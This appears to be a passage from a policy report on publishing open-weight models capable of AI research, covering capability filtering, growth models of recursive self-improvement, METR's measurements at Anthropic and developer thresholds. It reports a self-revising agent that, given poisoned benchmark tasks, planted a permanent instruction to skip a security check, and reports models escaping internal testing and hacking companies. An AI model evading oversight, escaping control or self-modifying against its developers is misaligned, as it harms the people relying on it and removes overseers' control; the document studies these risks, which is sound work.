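| Research on internals | Hardly works | Works | Works, but on older models | Partly; results may not hold for large models | Works, except on the removed abilities |
| Independent safety testing | Partly | Works, and before publication | Works if testers get early access | Does not test the large model | Tests only the filtered model |
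| Cyber defence | Works if the safeguards let defenders through | Works if approval comes before the attack | Leaves defenders with older models | Often enough for reading logs | Works less well, since attack and defence share knowledge |

Most commercial use would continue under any of these arrangements, although some users would pay more or wait. Every request in the OpenRouter figures went to a model hosted by someone else, so those customers were not using the weights themselves. Publication gave them a choice of hosts. Researchers who study models' internals and defenders who cannot send their data to an outside host would lose the most. Both groups are small enough to vet, at least compared with all business users.

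Vetted access has a serious weakness, however, because each approved organisation holds a complete copy of the model, and a single leak is as irreversible as publication. Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to prevent this, but none are ready. A developer could tie a model to particular secure hardware, which many users would not have. It could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. It could also release encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has roughly a hundred thousand times as many. For now, vetted access would probably have to be limited to a few recipients with good security, or to visits to a secure facility.

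Delay is simpler, and its value depends on what people do with the time. Ding and Anderson report that before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it reviewed the model's security and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems. Those organisations could then repair them. A delay motivated by concern about self-improvement would need another purpose, such as finishing tests, because there is no comparable list of weaknesses to repair.

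Clinics, small firms and others without a data centre lose the least if a developer publishes a smaller model instead, because they could not have run the large one. How much this reduces the risk depends on how small the model is.

### Removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is the most attractive of these options, because if it worked well, almost everyone could have the weights. Moonshot provided an unusually clear test of it in October 2026. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot thought the skill came from security-related content in some of the general training material and from security tasks in later training by trial and error. Moonshot removed both for the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

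It then compared the public version with one trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts to make the program run commands that the model chose, with the usual protections switched on. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

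| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering made the model fail twice as often as it otherwise would have, but it removed fewer than ten of the 57 points that the extra training had added to K3's score. About five-sixths of the gain in hacking ability remained in the released weights. An attacker who can try many targets, and try each more than three times, would probably notice the difference even less.

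Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in The Indian Express, was only to avoid weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The release meets that standard, because closed models that were already public did better, as did DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test. But the standard allows a more capable open model each time the leading closed models improve, and it sets no upper limit.

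Filtering has worked better elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, although one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It seems to last best when the developer removes a whole scientific or engineering field, and less well for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. But filters that remove a whole field also discard many harmless documents. And a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or a scientific paper. Amodei has more hope for modular training, in which developers try to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that they can leave out.

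### Why AI research skill is harder to remove

Hacking at least leaves recognisable traces in training data, such as exploit code and reports on particular flaws. Moonshot could find and delete much of that material, yet the model still solved four tasks in five, presumably because someone who understands programs well already has most of the skill needed to break them. Skill at AI research overlaps with ordinary programming even more. Developing a new model involves writing and debugging code, running experiments, reading charts, and making calculations faster or cheaper. Data analysts and software engineers routinely do the same things, and their employers are among the main customers for these models.

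A developer filtering out AI research as a whole field would have to remove machine-learning papers, textbooks and code from its training data. The resulting model would be much less useful to a company that wants to predict demand, detect fraud or fine-tune a model on its own records. It might not be much safer either, because machine-learning papers are mostly free online and an AI agent with internet access could read what its training had left out. Anyone with the weights could also train the missing knowledge back in.

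K3.1 Pro's results suggest that a filter not aimed at self-improvement would do little to limit it. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that the model scored 36.5 after the security cuts on PostTrain Bench, which tests how well one AI model can train another. Three leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 41.9 to 44.6.

A narrower release may be possible if the developer leaves AI research exercises out of the later stages of training, as Moonshot did with security tasks, but keeps general programming exercises. An automated researcher could differ from a good assistant largely because it has practised long projects, in which it chooses experiments, learns from failures and continues for days. Firms that want a model for customer service or translation would hardly notice the omission. But practice on long software projects may also improve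 the model's AI research, and Moonshot's comparison of versions trained with and without the security tasks covers only hacking.

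## How could publishing a model make self-improvement more dangerous?

A developer whose model is good at AI research can use it for that research without publishing it. The case against publication therefore depends on what changes when other people also have the weights. Publication might make self-improvement more dangerous in four ways, and a fact that matters for one may be irrelevant to another.

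### Four routes to danger

Publishing a model could give many more groups an automated AI researcher. The model would have to be able to do most of an AI research team's work, and the groups would need enough chips to run many copies of it and the resulting experiments. The groups would also have to lack access already to an equally good automated researcher. Many could rent a stronger closed model, so publication would make the most difference if developers of closed models refused to let customers use them for AI research.

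Published copies also run without the developer's monitoring. A developer that hosts its model might notice a customer using thousands of copies to design a successor, and could close the account. Publication removes that protection only if the developer watches for such projects and the people behind them would otherwise have been its customers. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) doubts the second condition. He points out that the power to revoke access comes from a contract with customers, and that the people Dario Amodei worries about were never customers. He is probably right about anyone who can already download a model of similar ability. But if a model is stronger than any published one, outsiders can use it only by becoming customers or stealing it.

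Publishing a model could also speed up a race between developers. A company that has fallen behind can skip part of the work by fine-tuning the published model, training its own model on the published model's answers, or using it as a research assistant. This becomes dangerous if the leading companies then hurry, for example by shortening their safety tests. The launch of Kimi K3 is only weak evidence of such a reaction. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai the day after the launch to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China, but there is no sign that any American company reduced its safety precautions in response.

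Open weights could even slow the leading developers by taking customers whose payments fund research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects this as a reason for concern, arguing that free models are little threat as long as customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers stop, the best models were not worth the extra price. But if customers did stop, the leaders would still have less money for the race. Krikorian cites an estimate by Mozilla, his employer, that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue, so closed developers seem to have kept most of the money so far.

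*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback between generations of AI with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above one, the effects of an improvement grow with each development cycle, and if it is below one, they fade. When organisations share their improvements, the number can be above one for the whole field even if it isn't for any single organisation. Suppose each of five laboratories turns an improvement into 0.4 further improvements of the same size in its own next cycle. If they work alone, their gains fade. If each improvement also produces 0.2 at each of the other four laboratories, the total is 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the gains compound. Publishing weights is only a partial form of such sharing, because it releases the finished model but not necessarily the methods used to make it.

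Finally, a modified copy might pursue its own improvement, either because somebody trained it to or because the training had an unintended effect. It would need the skill to improve itself, a goal that lasts through many rounds of changes, and chips to run on. It would also have to avoid being switched off, or have an owner who did not want to switch it off.

Primitive versions of such systems exist. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that revise their own prompts, memories, tools or weights. One of them, Hyperagents, has an agent that carries out tasks and a second that can rewrite both the first agent and its own procedure for making improvements. In an experiment, researchers planted misleading tasks in the benchmark that guided the revisions. The second agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to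 skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further revisions on a clean benchmark.

If a copy of a published model revises itself, it can pass a fault on to its successors without anyone planning it. It is uncertain whether the copy could become a much better AI researcher. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how well self-improvement loops work for frontier AI research.

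### When research speeds itself up

How dangerous any of these routes could become depends largely on whether automated research speeds up or slows down over time. A simple growth model shows what determines this.

Let *S* be the level of AI software, so that doubling *S* lets the same chips do twice as much useful research. Let *E* be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. The model assumes that

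*S* = *E*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research: each time cumulative effort doubles, software doubles *r* times. (It is not the ratio between successive steps that *r* stood for in the earlier example of an automated laboratory.) Once AI systems do all the research, the effort they add per month is proportional to the amount of compute, *C*, and to how much research each chip does, *S*:

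d*E*/d*t* = *kCS*, where *k* is a constant.

Doubling *S* requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but the automated workforce is twice as productive, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. Doublings get faster only if *r* is greater than 1. Calculus gives the same result, since the growth rate of *S* is *rkC* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*), which rises with *S* only if *r* is greater than 1.

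With *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last but takes 0.89 times as long. If the first takes a month, an endless series of doublings would take a little over nine months in total. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down.

The slower case may still be unsafe. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates its pace assuming that software first doubles in one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software about thirty times better in a little under a year. With *r* = 1.2, the same five doublings take about four months. Either pace would leave little time for safety tests, and *r* matters more for what happens after those five doublings.

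Even in the faster case, growth could not become infinite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this would require the time needed to complete the loop to rapidly approach zero, and training a leading model currently takes months. However, developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became thirty times more efficient, they could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. Forethought's earlier study concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

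### What a small group could do with the weights

Suppose a group with one hundredth of a leading laboratory's compute downloads a model as good as the laboratory's own. It starts from the same *S*, but its *C* is a hundred times smaller. Compute and time enter the mathematical model only as a product, so the group follows the same path as the laboratory a hundred times more slowly, and a high *r* does not help it catch up. If the laboratory doubles its software in a month, the group needs more than eight years. It would do better to wait for the next published model, which in Moonshot's case came after a hundred days.

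This result assumes that effort is proportional to compute, which probably underestimates small groups. A hundred times as many automated researchers would often duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this by raising research output to a power between zero and one. If the power were one half, a hundredfold advantage in compute would make the laboratory only ten times faster. A small group might also have an unusually good idea, but it could not run experiments that need more chips than it has.

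Assuming that the group starts from the same *S* as the laboratory also overstates the group's position. With the weights, the group has the laboratory's automated researcher but not the training data, the code or the records of failed experiments, so it would have to rediscover some of what the laboratory already knows about making such a model.

The danger from the first route therefore comes mainly from well-equipped organisations, such as competing companies and governments, and less from hobbyists. A hundred small groups would together have as much compute as the laboratory, so they could matter if they pooled their results, but they would have to coordinate very well to use that compute as effectively.

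### Is *r* greater than one?

Nobody can measure *r* in a fully automated laboratory, because there isn't one. Researchers estimate it from the past, when people did nearly all the work. If *S* = *E*^*r*, then software grows *r* times as fast as research effort, so *r* is the ratio of two growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times more efficient each year at a fixed set of tasks, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. In continuous rates, that is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. He also collected earlier estimates:

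| Evidence used | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Several kinds of software (Forethought) | None given | 1–4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, one study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central estimates of *r* are above one, but nearly all the ranges include one. Much of the uncertainty comes from measuring efficiency. The lowest of the four growth rates behind Tadepalli's figure would give an *r* of about 0.1, and the highest about 1.4. The lowest rate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which account for a small part of the progress since 2012.

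Tadepalli also thinks that efficiency is only one of two conditions. If AI systems become very productive at some research tasks but cannot do others, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, so AI must also take over those tasks quickly enough. He simulated both conditions 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and research accelerated by itself in 49% of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He has more trust in the finding that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the runs.

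### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

Automated AI research uses compute to run the researchers, run their experiments and train the finished model. Tadepalli's calculation covers only the first of these, and he names experiments as one of the biggest bottlenecks he left out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If researchers already have to wait for chips, adding a million more may only lengthen the wait.

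How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula in which a number *ρ* (rho) measures how easily one input substitutes for another. With equal weights on compute *C* and research labour *L*, the pace of progress is

(½*C*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

If *ρ* is negative, the inputs substitute poorly, and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour becomes unlimited. For *ρ* = −0.2 and *C* fixed at today's level of 1, the pace can never exceed (½)^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives this ceiling as roughly 30. That would prevent a runaway, but at the ceiling, progress that now takes a year would take twelve days.

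The value of *ρ* is unknown. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well compute and labour substitute for each other. Their estimates ranged from the two being good substitutes to researchers having to combine them in fixed proportions.

Forethought's earlier study lowered its range for *r* from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to account for the objection. Past software progress happened while compute was growing fast, and some of it may have depended on that growth. Researchers may also have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale, which they could not do with a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if *r* is 2, it takes about 0.7 times as long.

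Automated researchers might get around a shortage of chips by needing fewer for each discovery. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. The researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and use small models to predict how large ones will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts and better tools around a model, need little compute to test. These methods are plausible, but nobody has shown that they would be enough to overcome the shortage.

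Cunningham and colleagues suggest that progress might instead come in spurts. AI may be very good at optimising one part of model development and of little use for another. If two necessary processes each account for half of a model's computing cost, making one free only halves the total. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI might also become much better at such narrow tasks without becoming much more capable in general.

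The economists also tried to measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They calculated that, for this to happen, a one-point rise on an index combining many AI benchmarks would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain seems to have been about 9% per point, though it has been rising. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the economists, calls the calculation very loose and adds that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

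This dispute also affects how dangerous it is to publish a model. If experiments are the bottleneck, most people who download a model gain little ability to build a successor, because the download doesn't give them the chips to run those experiments. If clever use of a few chips is enough, acceleration is more likely and more of those people could take part in it.

### Does the danger lie inside the leading laboratories?

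The growth model also supports an objection to worrying about open weights at all. If a dangerous loop of self-improvement starts anywhere, it will probably start at a leading company, whether or not anybody publishes weights, because leading companies have the most compute, the strongest models and the research staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, although no system can yet design and build its successor alone.

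Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can continue forever. But it points out that nobody yet knows how to align AI, that is, how to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. So it's a mistake to think that responsible companies have everything under control and hobbyists are about to ruin it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which supports this view, and Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models escaped internal testing and hacked companies too.

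Even if the companies did solve alignment, they would stay about six months ahead of open models, according to the blog's forecast. They could use that time to find out what the next open models will be able to do, warn people and prepare defences. Raschka more recently estimated that the best open model is about three months behind, which would leave half as much time.

One reply is that the leading companies stay ahead only while they keep advancing. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticises a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress for ignoring open models, and argues that these models may be much riskier if the leading companies slow down. A slowdown might make those companies' systems safer while other groups continued working with published weights. This is a serious problem for self-improvement, because governments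 would most want a slowdown when automated research was becoming dangerous. Open weights would make that slowdown harder to maintain, even if they had not contributed to the danger.

The objection is strong as a point about priorities, because a government that restricted publication but ignored developers' internal work would miss the place where self-improvement is most likely to start. But publication could still add risk, particularly once the leading companies are trying to be careful.

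### Howard's proposal to share the best model

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, thinks the dangerous policy is to reserve the best models for their makers. In a thread that Willison reproduced on 10 June 2026, Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else has access to it. He argued that the frontier would then "by definition" not advance, and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for such research while saying it would sabotage others who tried.

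Anthropic seems to have dropped that restriction soon afterwards. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) recalls that the company reversed course after researchers criticised it for altering a model's behaviour without telling users. He thinks the larger problem was that Anthropic had assumed it had the right to make that decision.

The frontier could still advance under Howard's proposal, though. If the second-best laboratory used the top model to build a better one, it would become the new leader and the rule would then apply to it. The proposal might still slow progress, because the company with the best model would have to leave the work to others, who may have less compute or expertise. If the others are nearly as well equipped, the effect would be small.

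The proposal also does not require published weights, since hosted access would be enough for the other laboratories. Howard wants to open up self-improvement as widely as possible, not slow it, and he offered the rule as a test for companies that say they want a slowdown.

His argument about power is harder to answer. If a developer withholds a model that can do AI research but keeps using it, the restriction increases the developer's advantage over everyone else. Under the growth model, the advantage grows further because the developer probably has more compute too. A rule against publication therefore needs to cover what the developer may do with the model in private.

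### Would an AI system want to improve itself?

The fourth route depends on a copy of the model pursuing its own improvement, and some writers have assumed that any capable system would. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Omohundro's 2007 claim that "any system which acts in a rational way will want to self-improve itself". The usual argument is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, from curing diseases to making paper clips.

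In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) uses the standard argument for AI risk to challenge the assumption that an AI would want to improve itself. By "want" and "fear" he means only that a goal-directed system would act as if it had such attitudes. People have reason to fear a more capable AI because its goals may differ from theirs, and an AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same problem. In his example, an AI told to make paper clips creates a stronger one to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on.

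Copying its goal into a successor does not necessarily help the first system. If the goal gives the first system credit only for paper clips it makes itself, an exact copy gives the successor credit only for its own. The two then compete for the same steel, and the successor is better at getting it. The first system could try to make both pursue one shared goal, or modify itself instead of building a separate successor, but Salib thinks most of the difficulty would remain.

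Whether such a system improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. If it can recognise the danger before it can solve alignment, it has reason to wait. Salib considers this order likely because people of ordinary intelligence can see the risk, while experts have not solved alignment. He also argues that AI systems could cooperate better than people to avoid an arms race. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

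That condition limits how far the argument supports releasing open weights. On the other three routes, people decide to use a model for research, and the model only has to do the work. Today's models help develop their successors when their developers tell them to. Salib accepts that people could build dangerous systems without any AI choosing to improve itself.

Even on the fourth route, publication weakens the protection Salib describes. People who can train a published model to stop refusing requests could also try to train away any reluctance to improve itself, or make self-improvement its goal. They could make many versions, and Salib's argument might hold for nearly all of them but fail for one, although that one would need enough compute to make progress.

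## Can a model's self-improvement risk be tested before release, and what do tests show?

Juniper's developer can test how good the model is at AI research before releasing it. No test covers the whole risk, because the developer cannot know who will download the weights or how many chips they will have. But a model that is poor at AI research and hard to train to be better at it adds little to the danger of self-improvement, whoever downloads it.

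### Tasks taken from AI research

Most tests use AI research tasks that a computer can score. In one, Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, while Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. PostTrain Bench, the test used on Kimi K3.1 Pro, also uses such tasks.

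Developers can repeat these tests cheaply and compare one model with the next. But the tester chooses the problem and the measure of success, which is a large part of a researcher's job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an attempt to test this kind of judgement. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and checked whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time the following April.

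A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people do in the same time. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. METR had 61 experts work on them for eight hours at a time and gave AI agents the same problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but the comparison shows that results on short tasks can mislead about longer work such as real research projects, which last for weeks or months.

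METR also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It times experts on many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Next Web reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. At that pace it grows about eightfold a year, instead of a little over threefold.

Comparing models with human experts takes more of the experts' time as models improve. If a benchmark has fifty tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, and two experts attempt each task, the testers need 3,200 hours of expert time before they test any model.

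### Measuring real work

Developers also try to measure how much AI contributes to their own research, and code is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic found that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since line counts measure quantity and not quality.

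Another method is to ask the staff. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. In its own survey in May, METR asked separately about speed and value, which can differ a lot. Someone who builds a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours is twelve times faster, but may not have made the chart if it still took two hours.

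Anthropic earlier relied on a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and objected to the survey's small sample, question wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A randomised trial would normally be better evidence. Researchers let developers use AI on some tasks, forbid it on others, and compare the times. But METR found that developers now avoid submitting tasks they would hate to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the speedup measured without them would be too low.

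In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is striking, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may class as "leading" what a researcher would call helping. Anthropic also has an interest in its product appearing capable.

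The figure is also a poor measure of pace. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% one piece after another at their old speed, the research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). In practice Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true speedup could be much larger.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined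 internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR measured the pace of improvement using Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

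The estimate depends quite heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw no shortage of chips, data or new ideas serious enough to stop progress in the next twelve months. This is some evidence against the view that experiments will soon be the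 bottleneck, but METR had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project and was not confident.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because compute grows and because researchers find better software. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share in it.

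Researchers also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so with a fixed number of chips, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so she guesses that it currently takes about ten times as much.

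That is close to the twelvefold speedup in the staff polls, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the result depends on the assumed relationship between labour and software progress. If progress rose with the cube root of labour instead of the square root, the same calculation would give 8 to 27, before allowing for ideas running out.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact the public version and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Cotra, this includes the reasons for thinking that AI is responsible. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how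 to go faster. If METR is right, the second reason is a good one, and the best evidence about self-improvement may be too dangerous to publish.

Anthropic's models have likely been improving considerably faster than before, and AI is fairly likely to be the main reason, though there is less public evidence for that second claim. None of this shows what someone outside Anthropic could do with a model's weights.

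### The thresholds developers have set

Several developers have published safety frameworks that contain capability thresholds. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes these frameworks as sets of if-then commitments. If a model's ability crosses a threshold, the developer must apply a safeguard it chose in advance. Nearly all the frameworks cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but not all cover AI research.

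| Developer and date of the framework | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical": a superhuman research agent; or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
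| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates; or a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models |
| Meta, February 2025 | None; the thresholds cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons |

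Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba seem not to have published a threshold for AI research. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a 2025 framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. The laboratory has used the framework to test existing models for autonomous AI research that people could not control. But the framework does not bind the companies that publish China's strongest models.

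*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic reached its threshold. In August, the company thought that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). On 10 November, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had reached the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can apply to the company's pace as well as to a single model.

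It makes sense to allow for expectations, because the research behind an acceleration is months old by the time benchmark scores show it. But this leaves outsiders with even less to check, since Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

The threshold is also hard to apply precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Reasonable methods produce results between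 1.1 and 2.9, so nobody can measure the pace well enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to record critical development work, look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and do more security research and alignment testing. These precautions are meant for a company's internal work, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to publish a model.

The thresholds are also awkward to use for that decision. A company's pace depends on its chips and staff as well as its model. If Juniper's developer is short of chips, Juniper might barely speed up the developer's research, which would remain below a threshold like Anthropic's. A better-equipped company that downloaded Juniper could benefit much more. A threshold for publication would have to be based on how much faster a standard group of researchers, with a fixed number of chips, worked with Juniper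 than with the best model they could already get. No developer's framework seems to define its threshold that way.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Tests on closed models would help predict what open ones will soon be able to do if the lag between them were known. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate of this lag for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

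AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's model did about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that type.

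Other estimates are similar. A Lyptus Research study of hacking found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. For general ability, AISI cites outside data that suggest four to eight months, and Raschka more recently estimated three months for the best Chinese model.

There seems to be no comparable figure for AI research, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. PostTrain Bench comes closest, since it has scores for open and closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was five to eight points behind. We would need to know when a closed model first reached Kimi's score to convert those points into months. Even then, a single benchmark that covers only part of AI research would be a poor basis for a rule.

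If leading developers improve their models twice as fast as before, a model four months behind is missing as much progress as one eight months behind at the old pace. All these estimates also use models the public can buy, whereas a developer's own researchers may be using something stronger. An open model could therefore be close to the best products on sale and still be well behind the systems that are speeding up research at Anthropic.

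### Testing what others could turn the model into

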